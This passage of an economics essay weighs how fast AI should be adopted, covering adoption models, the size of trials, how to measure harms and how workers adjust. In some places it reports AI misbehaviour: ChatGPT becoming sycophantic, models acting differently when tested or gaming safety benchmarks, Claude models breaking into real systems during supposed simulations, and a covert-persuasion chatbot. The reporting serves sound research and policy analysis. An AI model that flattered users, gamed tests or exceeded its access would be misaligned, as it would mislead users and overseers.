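Firms may also switch to AI in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Suppose, with invented figures, that social media companies would do damage equal to 5 times their output and bear 1.2 times their output themselves, while trucking companies would do damage equal to 1.5 times their output and bear all of it. With growth of 2.6 percent, social media companies switch after 21 years and trucking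 companies after 24. The planner would also switch trucking after 24 years but social media only after 43. Total adoption could match the planner's path even while the wrong sectors were using the technology. Keeping the most dangerous sectors out until a set date can correct this order, but a use tax at the same rate for all sectors only delays adoption.

### How much depends on the assumptions

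Changing one assumption at a time moves the planner's path by decades.

| Assumption changed | Share at year 30, growth of 2.6% | Share at year 30, growth of 3.8% | Years to full adoption, growth of 2.6% | Years to full adoption, growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 14% | 43 | 59 |
| Initial belief of 10% | 81% | 33% | 32 | 46 |
| Disaster arrives after 5 years on average | 100% | 100% | 21 | 25 |
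| Discount rate of 5% | 58% | 89% | 36 | 32 |
| Stuck sectors can leave after 20 years | 100% | 100% | 25 | 15 |

The initial belief of 20 percent has a weak basis. In a 2022 survey, AI experts gave a median estimate of about 10 percent for existential risk, and Acemoglu and Lensman doubled this to allow for lesser misuses, though nothing in the survey supports doubling. The survey also concerned existential risk, whereas in the model the economy continues after a disaster, and half of the sectors that had adopted the new technology return to the old one. Using 10 percent instead brings full adoption forward by 11 to 13 years.

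The time a disaster would take to arrive is also a guess. If it would take 5 years on average instead of 20, the belief falls faster and the planner finishes in about half the time.

The discount rate matters even more for the faster-growing technology. The model works only if growth is below the discount rate, because otherwise the present value of the future is infinite. A discount rate of 4 percent therefore rules out more than half of the range in the McKinsey forecast, which would take growth as high as 5.6 percent. The 3.8 percent case is just below the limit, so the present value of its damages is 500 times their first-year amount. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the multiple is 83 and the paradox disappears from the example, because the planner adopts the faster-growing technology sooner than the slower-growing one.

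The assumption that sectors stay stuck permanently has the largest effect. If they could return to the old technology after 20 years, the planner would finish adopting in 25 years with slower growth and in 15 with faster growth, so the paradox disappears here too. Few technologies can never be abandoned, and 20 years is a long time for a school system or a hospital to need to abandon one. As in the two-period example, keeping the ability to return to the old technology, even slowly, could replace much of the delay.

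Another assumption is that the danger becomes known whether or not anyone uses the technology. If a disaster is coming, there is about a 60 percent chance that it strikes during the 18 years when nobody uses the slower-growing technology, so it would harm no one. This makes waiting very attractive. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption as a simplification, since people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls learning about harms without adoption "lab learning" and argues that faster adoption is generally better if people can discover harms only through use.

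In the published example, the new technology also improves without being used. The slower-growing one is already 11 percent better than the old technology when the first sector switches to it. Real AI companies, however, depend on customers for revenue and for evidence of what works. If quality improved only with use, delay would reduce future growth as well as current output, and the best path would be faster. The example also delays adoption by assuming that the old and new technologies start out equally good. If the new technology began 22 percent ahead, the planner would have switched a third of sectors to the slower-growing one by year 20, compared with 3 percent in the published example.

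The assumption of risk neutrality works in the other direction. By year 40 with the slower-growing technology, the damage from stuck sectors in a disaster would exceed the economy's entire output. A planner who only adds up expected gains and losses accepts a small chance of this, whereas one who disliked risk would probably limit adoption well before that point. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that risk aversion and the exact form of the damage could change the results a great deal, and they leave both for later work.

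### What the critics said

The economist Tyler Cowen responded within weeks in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). He was glad someone had started to work out which assumptions a case for slowing AI might need, but listed three considerations that favour speed. Early use, especially if selective, may help people learn. Rival nations may have worse values and less reliable safety procedures. And a central regulator might make AI riskier, for example by pushing development into open-source forms that are harder to monitor.

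On the point about rivals, Quartz replied that a country would still need clear rules to set itself apart from them. If people fear AI for mass surveillance, the country should pass laws against it instead of building it first.

Cowen also wanted a model that explains the risk of serious harm instead of taking it as given. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, policy cannot change how likely a disaster is. A planner can only limit how many sectors it affects. The model therefore leaves out both Cowen's clumsy regulator and a benefit of delay. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) point out in *Technology Speed Limits* that scaling up slowly allows time for safety research and new laws, which may reduce the harm itself. Acemoglu and Lensman note that faster adoption can become the best choice if regulation can prevent misuse.

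*AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, objects to the method. It traces Acemoglu and Lensman's model to the Ramsey framework, which economists also use to estimate the social cost of carbon emissions, and says that the framework has a weak scientific basis. Ramsey's theory is mainly about how much a society should save, and nobody saves in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Both do assume a single household that discounts its future welfare, and the model's results are sensitive to the discount rate. But doubts about discounting do not necessarily favour faster adoption, because a lower rate makes the planner more cautious. Once the rate falls to the technology's growth rate, the model no longer gives an answer.

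## Does using AI teach us more about its harms than waiting does?

Much of the case for delay in Acemoglu and Lensman's model depends on learning about AI's harms by waiting. In a 2025 model published in the journal Economic Policy, Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, assumes instead that we learn about them by using AI, and finds a case for faster adoption. His reasoning is sound, but it supports a trial large enough to be informative, which may be far smaller than full adoption.

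### Gans's model

In each of two periods, a planner chooses the share of the economy that uses AI. Full use yields a benefit b per period. There is a probability μ that AI is harmful, in which case full use also does damage d per period, where d is larger than b. The damage can go unnoticed at first. If AI is harmful and a share x of the economy uses it in period one, the regulator receives a signal of harm with probability x, so a release to 30 percent of the economy has a 30 percent chance of exposing the problem. False alarms never happen. After a period without a signal, Bayes's rule gives

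new belief = μ(1 − x) / (μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ)

If nobody uses AI, the belief stays at μ. If everyone does, silence proves that AI is safe.

Suppose first that users can switch back. Full adoption in period one is then worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

where δ is the weight on period two. The last term is smaller than b because the planner continues only if AI turns out to be harmless. With a benefit of 10, damage of 50, a 30 percent belief in harm and equal weight on both periods, the planner loses 5 on average in period one and gains 7 in period two. Without the prospect of learning, the planner would expect to lose 5 in each period and would not adopt at all. The loss in period one is the price of the information.

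A partial release can be worse than releasing AI everywhere or not at all. Releasing it to 40 percent of the economy brings an expected loss of 2 in period one, and if no sign of harm appears, the planner's estimate of the probability that AI is harmful falls only to 20.5 percent. AI breaks even at 20 percent, so the planner would stop with or without a signal, and the release would have caused a loss without changing the decision. When users can switch back, the best choice in Gans's model is always to adopt everywhere or nowhere.

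If users cannot switch back, early adoption still provides information, but the early adopters cannot act on it. The table gives the best share in period one for the same benefit and damage. (It is worked out from Gans's payoffs, because his 2024 draft has slips in some of the formulas.)

| Belief that AI is harmful | Nothing to learn | Use teaches, users can switch back | Use teaches, users cannot switch back |
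|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| 22% | 0% | 100% | 44% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If there were nothing to learn, the planner would adopt everywhere at 15 percent and nowhere at 22 percent. When learning is possible, the planner adopts in only part of the economy in both cases. At 15 percent, it holds some sectors back so that they can benefit from what is learned, and at 22 percent, it adopts in some sectors in order to learn. Irreversibility therefore weakens the argument for speed but does not always outweigh it.

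Under lab learning, by contrast, the planner learns no more by adopting AI than by waiting. If users can switch back, the planner adopts early only if AI is worth using on present beliefs. If they can't, which is the case Acemoglu and Lensman studied, an optimistic planner may still wait.

### Which harms only use reveals

Gans thinks lab learning works when a product behaves in the lab much as it will in the world. Regulators already screen such products before sale, including drugs, medical treatments and building materials. Lab learning works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and then change how millions of people behave. In schools, generative AI makes it harder to assess pupils and could discourage them from working, but over a longer period it could also give them personal tuition. A short study might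 detect the discouragement but miss the benefit of tuition, and regulators would then hold back something useful.

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain summary of the article, adds misinformation and the replacement of workers to the harms that are hard to assess without deploying AI. It concludes that if a pause would teach us nothing, the only option is to push forward, unless we are really worried. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has made a similar case for his own products, saying that the way to address the risks is "to ship product and learn".

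### How limiting the harm changes the argument

Governments can also prepare for harms before they know which ones will occur. Gans suggests investing in cybersecurity, social insurance and tools against misinformation. He also proposes a digital library of historical records with tamper-proof time stamps, so that people could check suspicious photographs or documents against it. He wants public funding for a wider range of AI designs, because users will need a safer alternative if a regulator discovers a harm.

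Such measures make adoption more attractive but weaken the case for adopting in order to learn. In the example with a 30 percent belief in harm, news before period two is worth 7, because the planner earns 7 with it and nothing without it. If better defences cut the damage from 50 to 20, the planner would earn 4 in period two even without news, so the news would be worth only 3. If users can switch back, full adoption in period one would be worth 11 instead of 2, but learning would account for less of that value. Gans therefore calls harm reduction and learning through fast adoption substitutes. If users cannot switch back, smaller damage also gives an optimistic planner less reason to hold sectors back.

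### How large does a trial have to be?

The earlier two-period example, with a benefit of 10 per period and a 30 percent chance of a harm of 50, can be used to compare a trial with full adoption. As before, early adopters cannot switch back and the harm can occur only in period two, whereas in Gans's model it can occur in both periods. Suppose now that the news is certain to arrive if at least 40 percent of sectors adopt in period one, and does not arrive otherwise.

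No adoption: 0

Full adoption: 5, as before

Trial in 40 percent of sectors: 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.2

The sectors in the trial take the same risk as under full adoption, but the other 60 percent adopt only after good news. A trial in 39 percent of sectors would be worth 1.95, because it would produce no news and the rest of the economy would never adopt. A trial in 60 percent would be worth 5.8, because it would expose more sectors than necessary. Gans is therefore right that doing nothing is the worst choice here, but the 40 percent trial is better than adopting everywhere.

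A trial also compares well with waiting for research that doesn't involve using AI. Waiting is better than a trial in 40 percent of sectors only if the research has more than an 89 percent chance of settling the question in time. If a trial in 10 percent of sectors were enough, the research would need more than a 97 percent chance.

The result depends on how information grows with the number of users. Under Gans's rule, the chance of detecting harm equals the share using the technology. The best trial in this example would then cover 92 percent of sectors and be worth 5.08, barely more than full adoption. Both this rule and the 40 percent threshold are assumptions.

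Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, use a more flexible rule. They write the chance of getting information from n test users as

(n/κ)^α

up to a maximum of 1. Here κ is the number of users at which information is certain, and α is between 0 and 1. If α is one half, testing on a quarter of κ already gives an even chance of learning something. The first users teach the most, so when full release is too risky, some testing is always worthwhile in this model, provided that the developer can withdraw the product and testing has no fixed cost. But κ can be as large as the whole population, in which case only full release is sure to be informative.

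When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented their work, many people thought it implausible that a company would restrict a release in order to learn about risks to society. The researchers now cite Project Glasswing, a restricted release of the Claude Mythos model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, as an example. Gans's recommendation is also more modest than "accelerate". *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a Project Syndicate article adapted from one of his lectures, calls for more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, and for ways to make adoption more reversible.

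### When a trial is informative

Some harms appear only when many people use a technology. On the job platform Freelancer.com, a carefully tailored application used to be a sign of a capable worker. A trial of an AI writing tool with ten applicants would have shown mainly that their applications improved. Once anyone can produce a tailored application, it no longer helps employers find the best workers. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert simulated a market in which applications no longer helped employers do this at all. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*.

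Even so, the effect was visible without a full rollout. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a cover-letter tool that a platform had given to only some of its workers. The correlation between tailored letters and replies from employers immediately fell by 52 percent, and employers began to rely more on work histories. A trial could therefore reveal this harm while leaving out many workers, as long as it was large enough to change how employers read applications.

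Other harms take time to appear, and adding users does little to speed this up. Governments banned leaded petrol and the refrigerant Freon, which Gans offers as warnings, only after decades of use. If a harm takes ten years to develop in each user, doubling the number of users won't make it appear in five. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for this by letting short-run and long-run harm differ, so a test can understate or overstate the later harm. A sensible trial for a slow harm is small, starts early and runs for a long time.

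Trial users may also differ from later ones, or the trial may measure the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to ChatGPT on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company had released it to everyone by 25 April. Two days later it was clear that the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the old version on 28 April, and the process took about a day.

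This episode supports Gans in one respect, since wide use exposed the problem within days and the company could reverse the change. But a larger trial of the same kind might not have helped. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the trial relied on measures such as users' ratings, which did not pick up the problem, and that the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. People were also asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more often than a year earlier, so earlier experience was a poor guide to the harm flattery could do.

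Finally, Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption could itself raise the risks, although it could also teach particular sectors how to use the technology safely. In the two-period example, the 40 percent trial remains better than no adoption as long as it doesn't push the chance of harm above about 54 percent. That margin is wide, but it depends on the harm being limited to the sectors in the trial. If a harmful trial did the full damage of 50 to the whole economy, for instance because criminals copied the software, the trial would be worse than no adoption even at the original 30 percent chance of harm, with a value of 8 + 4.2 − 15 = −2.8.

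### Learning from use and time together

In Gans's model, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's, the chance of discovering a harm depends on either use or time. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's, what society knows depends on both the scale of the technology and the date, and more scale or more time can only add information. Learning by doing risks locking in a dangerous technology because the scale can never fall in this model, while learning by waiting delays the benefits.

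An invented example of software that reads medical scans shows what each combination might reveal.

| | 10% of hospitals use it | 50% of hospitals use it |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Common errors in reading scans | Criminals find it worthwhile to attack the software |
| Year 8 | Doctors in those hospitals lose the skill of reading scans | Too few doctors in the country can still read scans |

Ten percent use in year 8 and 50 percent use in year 1 reveal different things, and neither can replace the other. Even both together may not be enough to predict the shortage of doctors, which appears only once use is wide and enough time has passed. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for such side effects. They also don't require what is learned from use to be independent of what is learned by waiting, because a later discovery can change how an earlier result is interpreted. For example, a laboratory might find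 in year 8 that the software misreads one type of tumour, and hospitals could then recognise the pattern in scans from year 1.

In the model, what society knows about AI's harms depends only on the date and the current scale of adoption, so society learns as much from software that half of all hospitals installed yesterday as from software they have used for eight years. This is wrong for harms such as the loss of skills, which depend on how long people have used the software. For such harms, society would learn less from a late, rapid rise in adoption than the model implies, and an early trial would be more valuable.

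Koh and Sanguanmoo use the model to argue for limits on how fast a technology may scale up, but they consider the 2023 call for a pause premature in hindsight. They write that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and that continued scaling has taught us a great deal about the benefits and dangers. These three years provide good evidence about harms that appear quickly, but little about harms that take a decade to develop.

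## Can the social harms of AI be measured before it spreads?

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a dilemma. Governments can easily change a technology while it is new, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought that the worst thing about cars was the dust they threw up from unsealed roads. Nobody at the time could have predicted the car's larger effects with enough confidence to justify limits on driving.

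The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model doesn't know whether a disaster is coming, but does know how much damage it would do in each sector and how quickly it would arrive. Real regulators would have to estimate both from pre-release tests, experiments, usage data or expert opinion.

### Tests before release

A test can show what an AI model is able to do, but the damage also depends on who uses it and for what. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to get from one to the other for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they calculate

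expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

and then subtract the harm that criminals would do without AI.

Tests give the most direct evidence about the chance of success. In one test, an AI model tries to break into a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps. No model released before 2026 completed all of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 3 to 56 percent, so the small number of attempts alone leaves the expected harm uncertain by a factor of about twenty. The success rate also rises with the computing power the model may use, and it may differ on a real network.

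For the other terms, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Most of their remaining numbers are their own rough assumptions, as they acknowledge. On the central assumptions, a company could keep the added harm of such a model below $1 billion a year only by cutting criminals' exposure to it to 1.5 percent of what public access would allow. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion a year, or between $13 billion and $133 billion across the interval for total cybercrime. These figures are all far above $1 billion, so the case against unrestricted public access holds despite the uncertainty. Whether access for trusted customers would be safe enough depends on the assumptions. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence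 to give any number.

Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers did not intend, is even harder to test for. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this claim for the evaluation organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

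METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. That did not settle the question either, because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

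Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than the company believes. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) adds that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only better at safety benchmarks.

METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic affects how much a planner can learn from years without a disaster. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each such year makes the planner more confident that no disaster is coming. But if nothing has gone wrong because AI systems were too weak to cause a catastrophe, those years provide little evidence about the safety of stronger systems, and the planner's confidence should grow more slowly than in the model.

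### How the setting of an experiment changes the harm

An experiment can measure how a technology affects people, but the result may depend on how the researchers get them to use it. Political persuasion is an example. In survey experiments with 19,145 people, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that AI models changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did. In most such experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a political topic with a chatbot, which few people do on their own.

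Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion in conversations where people chose what to talk about. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 registered American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Two other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these also had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds. The covert persuasion moved opinion on a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

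On a more sensitive scale that combines three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open effect was 0.36, about ten times as large. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates whether people receive a message from whether they accept it, which helps explain this gap. Only about half of the covert group received any argument for their chatbot's assigned side, which accounts for a factor of two. Those who did receive one moved by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the open effect, probably because a passing remark is less convincing. When basic income came up, the covert chatbot typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

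Velez and colleagues also made exposure more likely than usual. They chose a subject that comes up easily in conversations about money and work, and after five weeks they added economic news and suggested questions to the chatbot's home page. Even so, 40 percent of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned.

These two results could lead a planner to opposite decisions. In the earlier two-period example, with a 30 percent chance of harm, waiting was better if the harm would exceed about 43. Suppose the planner estimated the harm from political persuasion at 60, based on the open conversation, and would therefore wait. Scaling that estimate down by the ratio of 21 to 1 gives about 3, and the planner would adopt immediately.

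The smaller figure fits today's use better, but it could become too low. The hidden instructions were restrained, and a company willing to have its chatbot argue harder would probably persuade more people, at the risk of losing customers. Even in this experiment, people in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. People may also bring more of their political questions to chatbots. In late September 2026, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting.

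### Why data on actual use can disagree

Once a technology is widely used, researchers can see what people do with it, but they still have to estimate what would have happened without it. Studies of young workers published in 2026 show how difficult this is. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France (*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics,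 *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026).

These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because hiring reacts much faster than headcount. Suppose a group of companies employs 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 are young. Each year 30 percent of the young workers leave or grow too old to count as young, and the companies hire 300 more. If hiring drops by a fifth, to 240 a year, the number of young workers falls to about 870 after three years. That is a 13 percent fall in young workers but only a 1.3 percent fall in the total workforce, which normal fluctuations in business could easily hide. One researcher could then correctly report a 20 percent fall in hiring while another correctly reports no visible fall in headcount.

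An employment gap between two groups of occupations also doesn't show how many jobs have disappeared. Suppose exposed and unexposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and ten of them move from the first group to the second. The exposed group now employs 90 and the other 110, a gap of 18 percent, although everyone still has a job. A similar gap would appear if young people had lost work outright, so a planner who counted all of it as unemployment could badly overstate the damage.

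Other changes also affected hiring as AI spread. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and many technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. If, for example, youth hiring fell by 20 percent in exposed jobs and 15 percent elsewhere, a comparison would attribute at most 5 percentage points of the fall to AI. Some of that difference could still come from interest rates, because software companies are both sensitive to borrowing costs and highly exposed to AI.

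Economists will need better estimates of these losses for their models of displaced workers. Four years after the release of ChatGPT, almost a quarter of American firms use AI and researchers still disagree about the losses, much as Collingridge would have expected.

### What expert disagreement does to the model

Where data are lacking, modellers can ask experts, as Acemoglu and Lensman did when they based their 20 percent chance of a disaster on a survey. But experts disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median chance of 12 percent that, by 2100, AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting nearer events, gave about 2 percent. The two groups debated for months, but their views hardly converged.

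The table shows the results of Acemoglu and Lensman's published example when these estimates replace its initial belief. Growth for the new technology is 2.6 percent, and everything else is unchanged.

| Source of the initial belief | Chance that a disaster is coming | First sectors adopt after | All sectors have adopted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2% | 4 years | 15 years |
| AI specialists | 12% | 13 years | 35 years |
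| Acemoglu and Lensman | 20% | 18 years | 43 years |

In the table, a disagreement between two well-informed groups is enough to move full adoption by twenty years. The table can't show which path is right, because the catastrophe in the tournament is far worse than the disaster in the model.

The planner also needs to know how soon the danger would appear if it exists, in order to judge how reassuring a decade without signs of danger should be. Forecasts such as a 12 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 don't give that timing.

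### Counting rare harms

When a harm is rare, even a perfect safety record proves less than we might expect. Suppose the harm has a chance p of happening in each trial, and n independent trials pass without it. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence, we set this to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

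Statisticians call this the rule of three. The earlier drug trial with 3,000 patients could rule out only side effects that occur in more than about one patient in 1,000. Ruling out a side effect that occurs in one in 50,000 would take 150,000 patients.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Crashes on American roads were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate would need data on about 96 deaths.

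By June 2026 Waymo, an American robotaxi company, had driven its cars more than 270 million miles without a human driver, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). This is almost exactly RAND's distance, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths, whoever is at fault. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

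There is much better evidence about injuries because they are more common. In Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. As a rough check, RAND's average of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles implies about 208 over Waymo's distance. A reduction of 82 percent would leave 37, and with counts of this size, the uncertainty from chance alone would range from a reduction of about 75 percent to one of about 87 percent. A larger doubt is whether the human drivers in the comparison faced the same roads and traffic. Past miles are also weaker evidence when Waymo changes its software or sends its cars onto new kinds of road. Waymo could build this record only because regulators had already given its cars permits.

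For a disaster that would strike a whole society, each year counts as one trial. Four years without a disaster rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a yearly chance above about 53 percent. This figure comes from the full formula, because the shortcut 3/n is too rough for so few trials. Ruling out the 5 percent a year in Acemoglu and Lensman's example would take about 60 years without a disaster.

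Counting failures also requires someone to notice them and decide what to divide them by. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million, a rate about 2,500 times lower. The difference arises largely because the wider scan included many transcripts that had nothing to do with hacking. For a regulator, the useful rate is the rate among cases where the model had the chance to do harm, and somebody has to decide which cases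 those are.

### Institutions, skills and trust

Harm to institutions is harder to measure than road safety, where miles are easy to count and almost everyone agrees on what a fatal crash is. There are few elections to observe, for example. If twenty national elections passed without AI distorting the result, the chance of distortion could still be as high as 15 percent per election, by the rule of three at 95 percent confidence. Even that limit is too optimistic, because voters in different countries use the same few chatbots, so a flaw that had not appeared in one election could appear in many at once. People would also disagree about whether AI had distorted an election at all, especially if their own side had lost.

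Surveys can track whether people believe what they read, but AI's effect on trust is also difficult to measure because it extends to people who don't use AI. Someone who has never used a chatbot may still start to doubt photographs in the news. Comparing users with non-users would then miss most of the harm, because trust would have fallen in both groups.

The loss of skills can stay hidden for as long as the technology works. If software reads a hospital's scans accurately for ten years, the hospital's safety record looks better each year, while fewer of its doctors could take over if the software failed. The risk appears to fall even as the potential damage grows. A hospital can measure this harm by having doctors read a random sample of scans without help, but it has to start before the software arrives to have a baseline.

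### What a regulator can do without a probability

A regulator can sometimes make the right decision without knowing the probability of harm. The rule from the two-period example can be turned around to give the probability above which waiting is better:

p = b / (s × (H − b))

where, as before, b is the benefit per period, H the harm and s the share of adopters who cannot switch back, and waiting is sure to bring news. If the benefit is 10, the harm is 50 and nobody can switch back, waiting is better only when the chance of harm is above 25 percent. Suppose estimates of that chance ranged from 2 to 12 percent, as in the forecasting tournament. They would all be on the same side of the line, and the regulator could ignore the disagreement. If the harm were 200, the line would be at about 5 percent, and the disagreement would decide the matter.

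When nobody can give a believable range, the regulator can choose the option whose worst possible loss, compared with the best choice in hindsight, is smallest. In the same example, with a harm of 50, adopting everywhere is 30 worse than waiting if the technology is harmful, and waiting is 10 worse than adopting if it is harmless. If a quarter of the economy adopts first, the worst loss is 7.5, either from harm to that quarter or from benefits the other three quarters miss. Every other share has a larger worst loss, so staged adoption is the best choice here by this standard, even without counting what others would learn from the first adopters. The economist Charles Manski has long argued for diversifying in this way when the effects of a treatment or policy are uncertain.

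The method's obvious weakness is that whoever lists the possible harms has a lot of influence over the result. If the worst harm the regulator considers is 500 instead of 50, the best share to start with falls from 25 to 2 percent.

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct when they turn out to be mistakes, because he thought better forecasting would not solve his dilemma. Under the formula above, with a harm of 200, the regulator should wait if the chance of harm is above about 5 percent. If nine in ten adopters could switch back, that threshold would rise to 53 percent. Checking whether adopters can switch back is also easier than estimating the chance of a disaster. For example, an inspector can ask a hospital to turn off its software for a day and see whether the doctors can still read the scans.

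## Should adoption slow down so that workers can adjust?

Slower adoption can help workers even if the technology's effects are certain and the same jobs disappear in the end. Suppose 1,000 people in a town will lose their jobs and the local college can retrain 200 people a year. If the losses come gradually over five years, nobody waits for a place, but if they all come at once, the average wait is two years and some people will give up before their turn. This case for delay depends on how fast people can move into new work. A more direct alternative is to pay for retraining or make up the lost income.

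### How a queue builds up

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models such a queue for a whole economy. AI eventually takes over 35 percent of all work, and a tenth of that automation has already happened. The rest follows the logistic curve from the first section. The share of the workforce that loses its job each year is

0.35 × κ × a × (1 − a)

where κ is the speed of adoption and a is the fraction of the eventual automation that has happened so far. Speed changes only the timing, since 31.5 percent of the workforce loses its job sooner or later on every path.

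Levy Yeyati compares two speeds. At a speed of 0.30, *a* takes 14.6 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, and job losses peak at 2.6 percent of the workforce a year. At a speed of 1, the same rise takes 4.4 years, and job losses peak at 8.75 percent a year. The Census figures on American firms implied a speed between these two, but they measure any use of AI rather than how much work is automated.

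People who lose their jobs join a queue for retraining and job search. The number who find new work each year is

M = Z × (1 − e^(−1.26U/Z))

Here U is the number of people in the queue. Z is the adjustment capacity, the largest number whom retraining and job search can place in new work per year. The figure 1.26 is the yearly rate at which a person finds work when there is no crowding, which Levy Yeyati takes from the records of an American training programme. In the main scenario Z is 2.625 percent of the workforce. If the queue is also 2.625 percent, then

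M = 2.625 × (1 − e^(−1.26)) ≈ 1.88 percent of the workforce

| People in the queue (% of workforce) | People placed per year (% of workforce) | Average time to find work if the queue stayed this long |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Close to 0 | 10 months |
| 2.6 | 1.9 | 17 months |
| 5.3 | 2.4 | 26 months |
| 10.5 | 2.6 | 4 years |

Doubling the queue from 2.6 to 5.3 percent raises the number of people placed by only 28 percent, so each person waits longer.

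### Why some workers leave for good

On the faster path, people in the queue can also expect lower wages in their new jobs, because many others move into the same kinds of jobs at about the same time. In Levy Yeyati's main scenario, wages in the sectors that are hiring fall by about 9 percent if a tenth of the workforce moves into them.

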